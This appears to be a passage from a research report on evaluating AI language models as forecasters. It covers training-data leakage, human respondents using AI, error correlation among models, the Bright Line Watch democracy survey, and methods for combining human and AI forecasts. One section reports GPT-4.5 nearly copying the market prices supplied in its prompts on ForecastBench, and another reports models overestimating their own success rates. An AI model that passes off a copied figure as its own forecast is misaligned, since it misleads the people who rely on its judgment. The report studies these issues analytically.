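Testing models only on events after their knowledge cutoff removes most leakage through training, but the stated cutoff is not always reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. The model may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit,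 although a company can still add recent facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each question.

Web search can also leak outcomes. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo and allowed only pages from before October 2024, one result dated January mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the organization won that October. Search rankings can leak information even when the pages are dated correctly. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, which people came to associate with that date after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

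Researchers can build an archive of reliably dated news and search it with a simple program that counts matching words, so that later events don't influence the ranking of articles. The archive may still contain articles that someone edited later without notice. This kind of search also works less well, so the test may underrate a system that would normally use a better search tool.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. A test held in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who knows that the question has already been settled can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier collection and 10% in another were open to this kind of deduction. Test designers can avoid this by keeping only questions that would be settled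 by the time of the test whatever the outcome.

The strongest safeguard against all these leaks is to collect forecasts before the outcome exists, as ForecastBench does. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic statistics by asking models to estimate official figures in real time, before their release. This method doesn't help test the accuracy of forecasts for 2050, and it can't prevent a model from copying other forecasts, which also exist before the outcome.

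### Copying market prices

In ForecastBench's October 2025 results, GPT-4.5 ranked ahead of several newer models and led on market questions, but its forecasts closely matched the current market prices included in the prompts. The Forecasting Research Institute found a correlation of 0.994 between the two. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

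In August 2026, Dominus compared every forecaster on the benchmark with the market price it had received. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions were significantly less accurate than that price, and none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) beat the price. Chance alone would produce about two such results in a search this large. Dominus still takes them seriously because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis began.

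Dominus also calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench's 0-to-100 index is

Index = 100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*))

where *A* is a forecaster's average squared error minus the market's, and *C* is the market's own average squared error, 0.0769 in August 2026. The market price on the day forecasts are due has *A* = 0 and scores 72.3. Participants see a price that is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with *A* = 0.0076, so copying it scores 70.9.

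| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The second and third rows come from paired runs on identical questions and are the best evidence that exposure affects the results. Seeing the price raised the models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by copying it. The models could not search in these runs, so the score of 51.5 understates what a full forecasting system could do on its own. Three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster that copied the price would have.

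None of this proves that a particular system copies. A forecast close to the market price might come from the prompt, from a live market that the system found by searching, or from independent reasoning. Few cases are as clear as the *Financial Times* test of interest rate forecasts. Good Judgment points out that the AI system wrote in its explanation for April 2026 that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

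The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published a reply to Dominus. There may be little for it to dispute, since it reported the copying before Dominus did and confirmed to Dominus why it scores entries against the market. Good Judgment had complained in July that the parity announcement did not mention copying. That criticism seems fair, but Cassi's system scored well above the copying line, so copying the displayed price can't explain its result.

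*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a group that builds forecasting systems, measures how much adding a model's forecast to the market price improves predictions of outcomes. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the models' forecasts added almost nothing. This was true even of models that weren't given the price, so a forecast can add nothing to the price without being a copy of it.

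### Repeating the economists' forecasts

The median economist in the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues forecast American growth of 3.5% in 2050 under rapid AI progress. No market price exists for a model to copy, but a model that can search the web, or whose training data include the paper, could repeat the economists' figure without reasoning about the economy. Readers might then take the agreement as support for the economists' forecast.

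Researchers can measure this by asking the model the question with and without the economists' forecast in the prompt. The model's movement toward the human figure is:

*w* = (forecast with − forecast without) / (human forecast − forecast without)

Suppose a model forecasts 6% on its own and 4.5% after it sees the economists' forecast of 3.5%. Then *w* = (4.5 − 6) / (3.5 − 6) = 0.6, so the model has moved 60% of the way to the economists' forecast. The model needs to be run many times both with and without that forecast, and the measure is unreliable when the model's first forecast is already close to 3.5%.

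Two further versions would help to explain the movement. One gives the model the figure of 3.5% but labels it a random number. If the forecast moves nearly as far, the number is acting as an anchor and the economists' expertise explains little of the movement. The other gives the economists' written reasons without any figures. If the forecast still moves, that suggests the arguments made a difference.

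In all these comparisons, the model may already know the forecast in the run meant to withhold it. If it learned the figure in training, *w* could be close to zero because the model had already copied the forecast before being shown it. Researchers can ask the model what the survey found, but as with economic data, a failure to recall the answer is weak evidence that the model never saw it. They can also block the survey's web pages and record every search, but the model could still find the results in blog posts and news articles.

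The better safeguard is to run the models before publishing the human results. For a study that is already public, the closest substitute is to use a model released before publication. Its training data can't include the results, but it will usually be weaker than the latest model, so a difference between their forecasts could reflect ability as well as exposure to the results. Any model's training data will still include what economists wrote about AI and growth in earlier years.

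### Human respondents who consult AI

The groups also stop being separate if the people ask a model for help. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from online panels, and the estimates vary enormously:

- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.
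- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to its authors' own studies. One supposed participant wrote, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites an experiment in which up to 24% of participants used a model after the researchers had asked them not to.
- Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of Prolific users by Janet Xu and colleagues. About two thirds said they had never used AI for open-ended questions, a quarter sometimes did, and under 10% did so very often.
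- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026) covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The last one, which seems to be the study described in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents, which are programs that fill in a survey by themselves. People who ask a chatbot for an opinion and then type an answer are much harder to detect, and they matter more for a study of forecasts.

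None of these studies polled economists, AI experts or superforecasters, so the rate of AI use in expert surveys is unknown. Experts may care more about their reputations than paid participants do, but a survey as long as Karger and colleagues' gives busy people a motive to use AI. Forecasters also have a good reason to consult a model, since it may make them more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute expects that superforecasters may improve this way.

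Even moderate use of the model by human forecasters would narrow the differences the study is trying to measure. If 30% of the economists each moved halfway toward the model's forecast, the gap between the economists' average and the model's forecast would shrink by 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. The written reasons would probably converge as well, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model reasons similarly to economists because some economists had quoted it.

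The simplest test is to ask respondents which tools they used and promise, as Xu's team did, that admitting AI use will have no consequences. Researchers can also compare respondents' written reasons with answers they generated from popular models beforehand. A close match is grounds for suspicion, but the person and the model may only have drawn on the same sources. Xu and Malkin tested two safeguards, asking respondents not to use AI and disabling copying and pasting on the survey page. Neither can stop someone from reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and retyping it. Supervised interviews with a few respondents would prevent that during the interview, but respondents could still consult a chatbot in the weeks before.

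A study could instead randomly assign half its respondents to use a particular model and the other half to avoid AI. The difference between the two halves' forecasts would show how much using the model changes people's forecasts. If some in the second half used AI anyway, the difference would probably understate the effect.

### When exposure is ordinary learning

A rule against any exposure to other people's forecasts would exclude competent human forecasters as well as AI models. Economists regularly read one another's forecasts, and people don't usually regard their answers as contaminated. The superforecasters on ForecastBench received the market price, as the models did, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

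Whether exposure is a problem depends on what the researchers want to conclude. If they want the most accurate forecast, the model should read everything it can find, including the economists' answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it, because people who bet on a market face the same task. But if the researchers want to treat the model's agreement as a second opinion, exposure undermines the comparison. A model that has moved 60% of the way to the economists' median is mostly repeating their opinion, just as an economist who defers to a famous colleague is mostly repeating the colleague's.

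A reasonable standard is to count information as contamination only if the human respondents could not have known it when they answered. Papers and forecasts published before the survey pass this test, since a well-read economist could have learned from them too. The survey's own results do not, and a model that had access to them has an advantage over every respondent. By this standard, ForecastBench's market questions compare superforecasters and AI systems fairly, because both received the market price. But they are weak evidence that either group would have made the same forecasts without it.

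Researchers can also try to find out whether a forecaster has understood an argument or only remembered a number, by asking both people and models a few new questions that have no published answer. One such question is how fast the economy will grow in 2050 if AI progress is rapid but energy prices double. Someone who understands why electricity took decades to raise productivity can apply the idea to that question, but someone who only remembers 3.5% has nothing to adapt. Understanding an argument doesn't make a forecaster independent, however. If an economist and a model have learned the same mistaken argument from the same paper, both of their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

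## Whether AI forecasts add information to a human panel

The case for an AI group depends on whether models add information that the economists, AI experts and superforecasters don't. Even a model that hasn't copied anyone's forecasts can add nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the human forecasters.

### The argument for a fourth group

The proposal to poll AI models as a fourth reasoning style relies on an argument that Thinking Aides doesn't spell out. It has three premises and a conclusion:

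1. Comparative studies learn from the differences between groups.
2. AI models reason differently from the people in the study.
3. These differences come from how the models weigh evidence, not from the wording of the prompt or from copying.
4. So polling AI models is informative.

Disagreement between groups is not informative in itself. A program that picked growth rates at random would disagree with every group, but readers would learn nothing about the economy from it. When economists disagree with engineers, readers can guess why, because economists have studied earlier technologies and engineers have worked with this one. Readers know much less about where a model's forecast comes from, but they can judge a reason without knowing its source. If the reason given for a model's forecast of 6% growth is that robots will build more robots, an economist can examine that claim. Until a model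 has a track record on similar questions, its reasons are therefore more useful than its numerical forecasts.

It is also doubtful that models reason differently from people, since they learned from what people wrote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three language models with those of Metaculus's human forecasters in five subject areas. On questions that resolved before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the models tended to overestimate the chance of events in the same areas as the people did (r = 0.87). Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. With only five areas, the correlation could be a coincidence (p = 0.053), and on later questions it was −0.28. Even a model that got all its ideas from people might apply them differently, for instance by checking far more documents than a person has time for. If models did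 turn out to reason just like economists, it would be useful to learn that, but including them in every later survey would not be worth the money.

The blog post shows how easily a prompt can produce an apparent difference in reasoning. The blogger discussed the economists' survey with three chatbots and praised Claude for noticing that the economists had mixed up two kinds of obstacle. Trade wars and an aging population can offset the gains from AI, while chip shortages limit how much AI anyone can use. The blogger also credited Claude with questioning why the economists expected household incomes to keep rising. Claude developed both points, but the blogger's own prompt, reproduced below the post, had already raised them.

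Researchers can reduce this problem by using neutral prompts in several wordings, and can limit copying by running the models before anyone publishes the human results. If models from several companies still differ from the human forecasters in the same direction, the wording of one prompt can't explain the difference, though a bias that all the models share could.

If all three premises hold, AI forecasts can add information in two ways. A model's output can include a fact or argument that the human panel missed. One model is enough for this, and it doesn't have to be right very often. Including the models' forecasts can also make a combined forecast more accurate, depending on how similar the models' errors are to one another's and to the panel's.

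### What correlated errors do to an average

Error correlation measures how much two forecasters tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. It is 1 if their errors always rise and fall together and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

Suppose *n* forecasters each have errors with variance *s*², and every pair has an error correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors has *n* terms of *s*², one for each forecaster, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

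Variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Adding forecasters shrinks the second part, (1 − *r*)/*n*, but leaves *r* unchanged. An average of independent forecasters would have variance *s*²/*n*, so the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth, its effective sample size, is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / 6.4 ≈ 1.6 independent ones, while ten with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 10 / 1.9 ≈ 5.3. However many models are added, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation.

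| Error correlation | Three forecasters | Ten forecasters | Unlimited forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every model overestimates growth by half a point, so does their average. Spiro's three models shared a bias of this kind, overestimating the chance that events would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

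### How similar models' errors are

Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. For people, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, taken from earlier research. Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data, but removing the questions that looked most suspicious left the average at 0.78.

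That contrast probably exaggerates how different models are from people. On yes-or-no questions, all forecasters face the same unpredictable outcomes, which makes their errors correlate even when they have nothing else in common. Suppose every event is a coin toss, and two forecasters' probabilities scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error and the scatter contributes 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29 ≈ 0.86. Economists' errors correlate for a similar reason, since an unexpected pandemic would make nearly all of them too optimistic. A fair comparison would measure people and models on the same questions.

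Studies of other tasks also found that a panel of models is equivalent to far fewer independent judges than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the relationship between pairs of sentences. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and five of them were equivalent to almost 2. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. The problem is not limited to language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) sorted 58 models that forecast infectious disease into groups, and the first group contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86.

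*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They did so more often if they came from the same developer, and also if both were accurate overall. If this pattern holds for forecasting, the members of an AI group picked for accuracy will tend to make the same mistakes.

The forecasting company Mantic examined this trade-off in recent models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, start from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

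Squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

If two forecasters say 60% and 90% and the event happens, their average squared error is (0.16 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.085. Each forecast is 15 points from their average of 75%, so their average squared distance from it is 0.0225. The average forecast's squared error is the difference, 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625.

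The team looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a smaller model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. The best combination used two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, although Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The team chose the best of 101 combinations using the same questions it used for scoring and did not calculate confidence intervals, so these differences may partly be luck.

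Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models that could not search the web. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's knowledge cutoff, the average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A statistical method that used earlier questions to learn how to weight the models scored 0.241. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) and hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine models received negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when theirs rose.

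This is weaker evidence for the value of diversity than it seems. Douven found that a formula using only two of the models did almost as well, with a score of 0.243. Much of that formula's advantage over the simple average may come from correcting overconfidence, since it can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. However, the full statistical method separated likely from unlikely events somewhat better than the average did, which moving forecasts closer to 50% can't explain on its own.

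Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the human crowd's forecasts moved toward the models', but no further than their shared movement toward the truth could explain (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it can't rule out a small influence.

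### The Bright Line Watch survey

The July 2026 survey by Bright Line Watch is the best example so far of AI forecasts presented alongside those of experts and a forecasting crowd. From July 10 to 27, Bright Line Watch surveyed 568 political scientists about threats to American democracy. The crowd came from Metaculus, where anyone can compete for $10,000 in prizes by forecasting the U.S. Democracy Threat Index. The index consists of 39 questions about possible events, such as mass pardons of the president's allies, each posed for 2025–2026 and again for 2027–2028. Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch supplied the AI forecasts.

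All three groups forecast six of these questions. The table uses expert medians that Bright Line Watch adjusted because experts had been too pessimistic in the past.

| Event | Period | Forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator refuse to concede | 2025–2026 | Experts 14%, crowd 17%, AI systems 26–42% |
| A nominee for statewide office is blocked or removed from the ballot | 2025–2026 | All 2–5% |
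| The president suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court | 2027–2028 | All 4–11% |
| The Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure | 2027–2028 | All 46–61% |
| The government charges a journalist under the Espionage Act | 2027–2028 | All 13–30% |
| The president or another official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2027–2028 | Crowd 45%, experts and AI systems 11–24% |

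The AI forecasts differed from both the experts' and the crowd's only on concessions. On court orders, they agreed with the experts' forecasts, while the crowd's differed. The gap on concessions is hard to interpret because Bright Line Watch corrected the experts' forecasts for pessimism but not the AI forecasts. If the AI forecasts are also too pessimistic about such events, a similar correction would have narrowed the gap.

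The comparison between the AI systems and the crowd covers many more questions. For 2027–2028, the median AI forecast had a correlation of 0.88 with the crowd's across 38 questions. Some of this agreement comes from events that had already happened once in 2025–2026, which both groups expected to happen again. Without those events, the correlation was 0.65. These correlations are between the two groups' forecasts, not between their errors, and two accurate forecasters will agree because both are right. The systems may also have seen the crowd's forecasts.

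For 2025–2026, the correlation across 26 questions was only 0.30. Many of the largest gaps arose because Preseen or FutureSearch treated an event as having already happened, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the AI systems reasoned very differently from the crowd. The table shows six questions with such gaps, along with the status Bright Line Watch reported in August.

| Event in 2025–2026 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status |
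| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A senior military leader joins an election campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| A government department gives a company a $100 million benefit after it spends $1 million on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
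| The Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| The administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
| The president or another official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |

The two systems were right about the military leader. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty. FutureSearch also found that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded GEO Group a no-bid contract worth over $100 million after the company gave $1 million to a political committee linked to the president. Metaculus resolved both questions as Yes. After considering past cases that the two systems had cited, Metaculus annulled a third question, about mergers, because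 it misstated the agencies' roles and required information that was not public.

On seven questions, the AI systems cited past events as meeting the resolution criteria. Three of these claims led to corrections. In the other four cases, marked as open, Bright Line Watch judged that the evidence did not meet the criteria, so the systems had read them too loosely. Their probabilities are therefore unreliable on such questions, but the seven claims were worth checking because the crowd had missed all three problems. This is the clearest evidence that an AI group can add information to a human panel. A survey about growth in 2050 would gain little from this kind of help, though, because the events it asks about have not happened yet.

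The AI systems also disagreed with one another. Mantic missed Lacore's candidacy and was usually close to the crowd on these questions. For 2027–2028, FutureSearch gave events an average probability of 42%, compared with 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. Preseen's explanations averaged 1,513 words, compared with 404 for FutureSearch and 220 for Mantic, and often weighted several scenarios or built a statistical model. Many differences came from which period of history the systems used. For example, counting government prosecutions of opponents only since 2025 gives a much higher rate than counting them since Watergate.

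On eight questions for 2027–2028, the median AI forecast was at least 20 points from the crowd's. On five of these, all three systems differed from the crowd in the same direction. For example, the crowd gave a 66% chance that the president's net worth would reach four times its level before taking office, while the systems gave 14% to 31%. The systems split on others, such as whether at least two judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder. The crowd gave this a 79% chance, Preseen 27%, Mantic 50% and FutureSearch 87%. A study that polled only one system could therefore have found AI forecasts of political violence either above or below the crowd's, depending on the system it chose.

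In another part of the survey, experts, Preseen and FutureSearch had to assume that each of the six events had occurred and forecast what would follow, such as whether an investigation of an opposition figure would lead to charges. In one explanation, FutureSearch did not assume that the event had occurred. Some experts may have made the same mistake, but nobody can check because, to save time, they were not required to explain their answers. The written explanations made the AI forecasts easier to audit than the human ones here.

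### Results since the midterm elections

Only two of the six shared questions concern 2025–2026, and as of early December 2026 Metaculus does not appear to have resolved either. The question about ballots will be of little help in comparing the groups, whatever happens, because all their forecasts were between 2% and 5%.

The question about concessions seems more likely to resolve as No, as it did on Metaculus for 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. In the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026), a political scientist who helped run the poll said that many losing Republican candidates had quickly accepted defeat. In Alaska's Senate race, the Republican Dan Sullivan held out until late November but conceded a day after the state certified the result (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*).

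There are also reasons for caution. Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report suggesting that failures to concede may be more common than ever. In Kansas, Ty Masterson, the Republican candidate for governor, trailed by 5,557 votes the morning after the election and wanted the state to take another look at the count, according to KSAL's *Masterson Calls For “Another Look”*. Wanting another look is not a refusal to concede, and the question requires two refusals in competitive races.

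If the answer is No, the squared errors will be 0.020 for the experts, 0.029 for the crowd and 0.137 for the median AI forecast of 37%. One question is very little evidence that the people forecast better, even with a gap this large. The experts gave No a probability of 86% and the median AI forecast gave it 63%, so the result would favor the experts by odds of only 0.86 / 0.63 ≈ 1.4 to 1.

Two of the AI systems may also prove closer than the crowd on the experts' rating of American democracy, which they expected to fall less by the end of the year. In Langfitt (2026), *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, Brendan Nyhan of Bright Line Watch says that experts had widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results, which did not happen. If the rating stays near its July level or rises, the two systems' forecasts will have been closer than the crowd's.

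### Combining human and AI forecasts

An AI forecast can improve a human one even if it is less accurate. Let *h* be the typical size of the human panel's error, *a* the typical size of the AI group's error, and *c* the correlation between them. If neither group is biased, the weight on the AI forecast that minimizes the squared error of a weighted average is:

*w* = (*h*² − *cha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*cha*)

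This weight is positive when *c* < *h*/*a*. Suppose economists' growth forecasts typically miss by 1 percentage point and the models' miss by 1.25. The models then help if the correlation between their errors and the economists' is below 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the models is 29%, which reduces the average squared error by 11%. At 0.8, the models would add nothing, and giving the two groups equal weight would raise the average squared error by 14%.

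*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a study led from the University of Michigan, found that adding people to a strong model lowered accuracy. The study used 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. Language models and 346 managers compared the projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more, while three investors with MBAs ranked all 30. The researchers then measured how well each predicted ranking matched the final one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

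The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and the best human, one of the investors, scored 0.45. Combining their rankings gave 0.67. Combining Gemini's rankings with those of another strong model, GPT-5 Mini, gave 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant. Larger groups of models, people or both all did worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which human judgment adds noise to a machine's better judgment.

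This result applies to combinations that ignore each member's accuracy, and it depends on knowing which model is best. The researchers identified Gemini as the best only after the fundraising ended, and when they repeated the test with 26 other projects, the models' ranking changed considerably (correlation of about 0.54). Someone choosing a model in advance might have picked a much weaker one, since the models' average score was about 0.51. The managers' combined ranking scored only 0.19, yet their top five projects raised 85% of what the true top five did, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. So a group with little overall accuracy may still have useful information about the cases that matter most.

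Other studies have combined models with prediction markets. On one set of heavily traded markets, the AI system built by Alur and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. The best combination of the two gave the AI system about a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone. On market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and combining the system's forecasts with the market price did not help. But 0.075 is also the score of the version that had received the price as an input, so the price may have had little left to add.

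*ForecastGym* (2026) found no benefit from adding AI forecasts to the market's. The market alone scored 0.199 (lower is better), while the average of four models scored 0.224, about the same as the best single model (0.222). An equal mix of the models and the market scored 0.205, and a mix with only 20% weight on the models scored 0.200, still slightly worse than the market alone.

The formula explains why the two studies disagree. If we use the square root of a Brier score as the typical error, *h*/*a* is √(0.111/0.126) ≈ 0.94 in the study by Alur and colleagues and √(0.199/0.224) ≈ 0.94 in *ForecastGym*, so the AI forecasts were about equally accurate relative to the market. But the scores of the combined forecasts imply that the correlation between the AI's errors and the market's was about 0.81 in the first study and 0.94 in the second. The first AI system helped because its errors differed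 enough from the market's, while the *ForecastGym* models were right at the limit where they stopped adding anything. An AI group's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether it would improve a human panel's forecast.

Results from other kinds of prediction are mixed too. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) combined market prices with a model's forecasts of which words executives would use in calls with investors, and the combination did better than the prices alone. The model had started from the market price. The literature survey in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail experiment in which AI alone did best when demand was very uncertain and the horizon short, and a study of how long tasks would take in which people and AI together were more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, cites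 an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its prompt made it overconfident, though the experiment did not establish why.

People can also improve on a more accurate AI system if they handle only the cases where it is least confident. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI system was right on 87.7% of items in a rating task, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the items where the AI system was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the human raters on 71.3%. Using the human votes for those items and the AI ratings for the rest was more accurate than using the AI system alone (p = 0.012). This method depends on the AI system being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which researchers can test only where they already have outcomes.

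For growth in 2050, there are no outcomes yet from which to estimate *h*, *a* or *c*. Economists and models would probably share their largest errors, since a war or an invention that neither group expected would affect the accuracy of both forecasts. They might also share a mistaken belief about how slowly technology spreads. If the AI group forecast 6% growth under rapid AI progress and the economists 3.5%, any weighted average of the two would depend on a guess about the correlation. Readers could at least see from the separate forecasts that the groups disagree, and might learn why from the written reasons.

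## Asking AI models about the future of AI

Economists and AI models may share a mistaken belief about how slowly technology spreads. Researchers can already look for a similar mistake about progress in AI itself, because many forecasts can now be checked and most predicted slower progress than occurred. Any study of AI's economic effects depends on forecasts of AI progress, since respondents have to judge how likely rapid progress is before they can estimate the overall effects.

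Asking a language model about AI raises problems that matter less for questions about elections or oil prices. The model's knowledge of AI stops at its training cutoff, and it learned from text full of hype and doubt about AI. Its developer sells AI and has shaped how the model describes itself. If enough people trust the model's forecast, they may act on it and change the outcome.

### Knowledge that stops at the cutoff

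A model's training data ends before the test results for its own generation come out, so the data covers earlier models but not the model itself. Without a web search, the model's forecasts are therefore based on a less advanced field than the one that produced it.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and asked six models to predict when advances like these would become public. For advances after each model's cutoff, all six models predicted dates that were too late on average. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, even though their cutoffs are only two months apart. GPT-5.4 was 6.5 months late.

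Part of this lateness comes from the choice of questions, since every advance in the test had happened by March 2026. Suppose each of 100 possible advances is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A forecaster who knows this will give a median of five years for each. After two years, about 20 of them will have arrived, and on a test built from those 20, the forecaster's median would be too late every time. Wu and colleagues also asked one question that avoids this problem. The best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and they asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that level in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted, though this is only one question.

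Outdated information seems to explain only some of the error. When GPT-5.4 could search material from before its cutoff, its score for predicting dates improved by 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the exact month. Unrestricted search improved the score by a further 0.44. Wu and colleagues treat the larger figure as a gap in forecasting ability, but no forecaster could close it completely, because a model with unrestricted search can look up the date.

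A comparison of GPT-4o with people on 100 advances in AI is also hard to interpret, because the people answered after the advances had happened. After reading the same documents as the model, they were right on 73% of yes-or-no questions, compared with 52.5% for the model, and they also predicted dates better. They were supposed to skip anything they recognized, but general knowledge of how the field had developed could still have helped them. In this test, the models dated AI advances better than advances in chemistry, physics, biology and medicine, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.20 to 0.29.

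### Overrating AI in the present

If the hype in the training text had the stronger influence, models would tend to overrate AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) compared salary estimates from 11 models with official American records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title, from the ordinary one to the AI one, raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, but in the real data the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more.

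The models also had to estimate how many degrees and other qualifications university programs awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programs about 28% more than those for other computing programs, so a general bias toward computing can't explain the result. All 11 models erred in the same direction in both tests. Trabelsi and colleagues did not test whether the cause was the training text or something the developers did later.

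Models also tend to overestimate their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them. Even after several failures, every model predicted it would succeed more than half the time, although some learned to decline more jobs.

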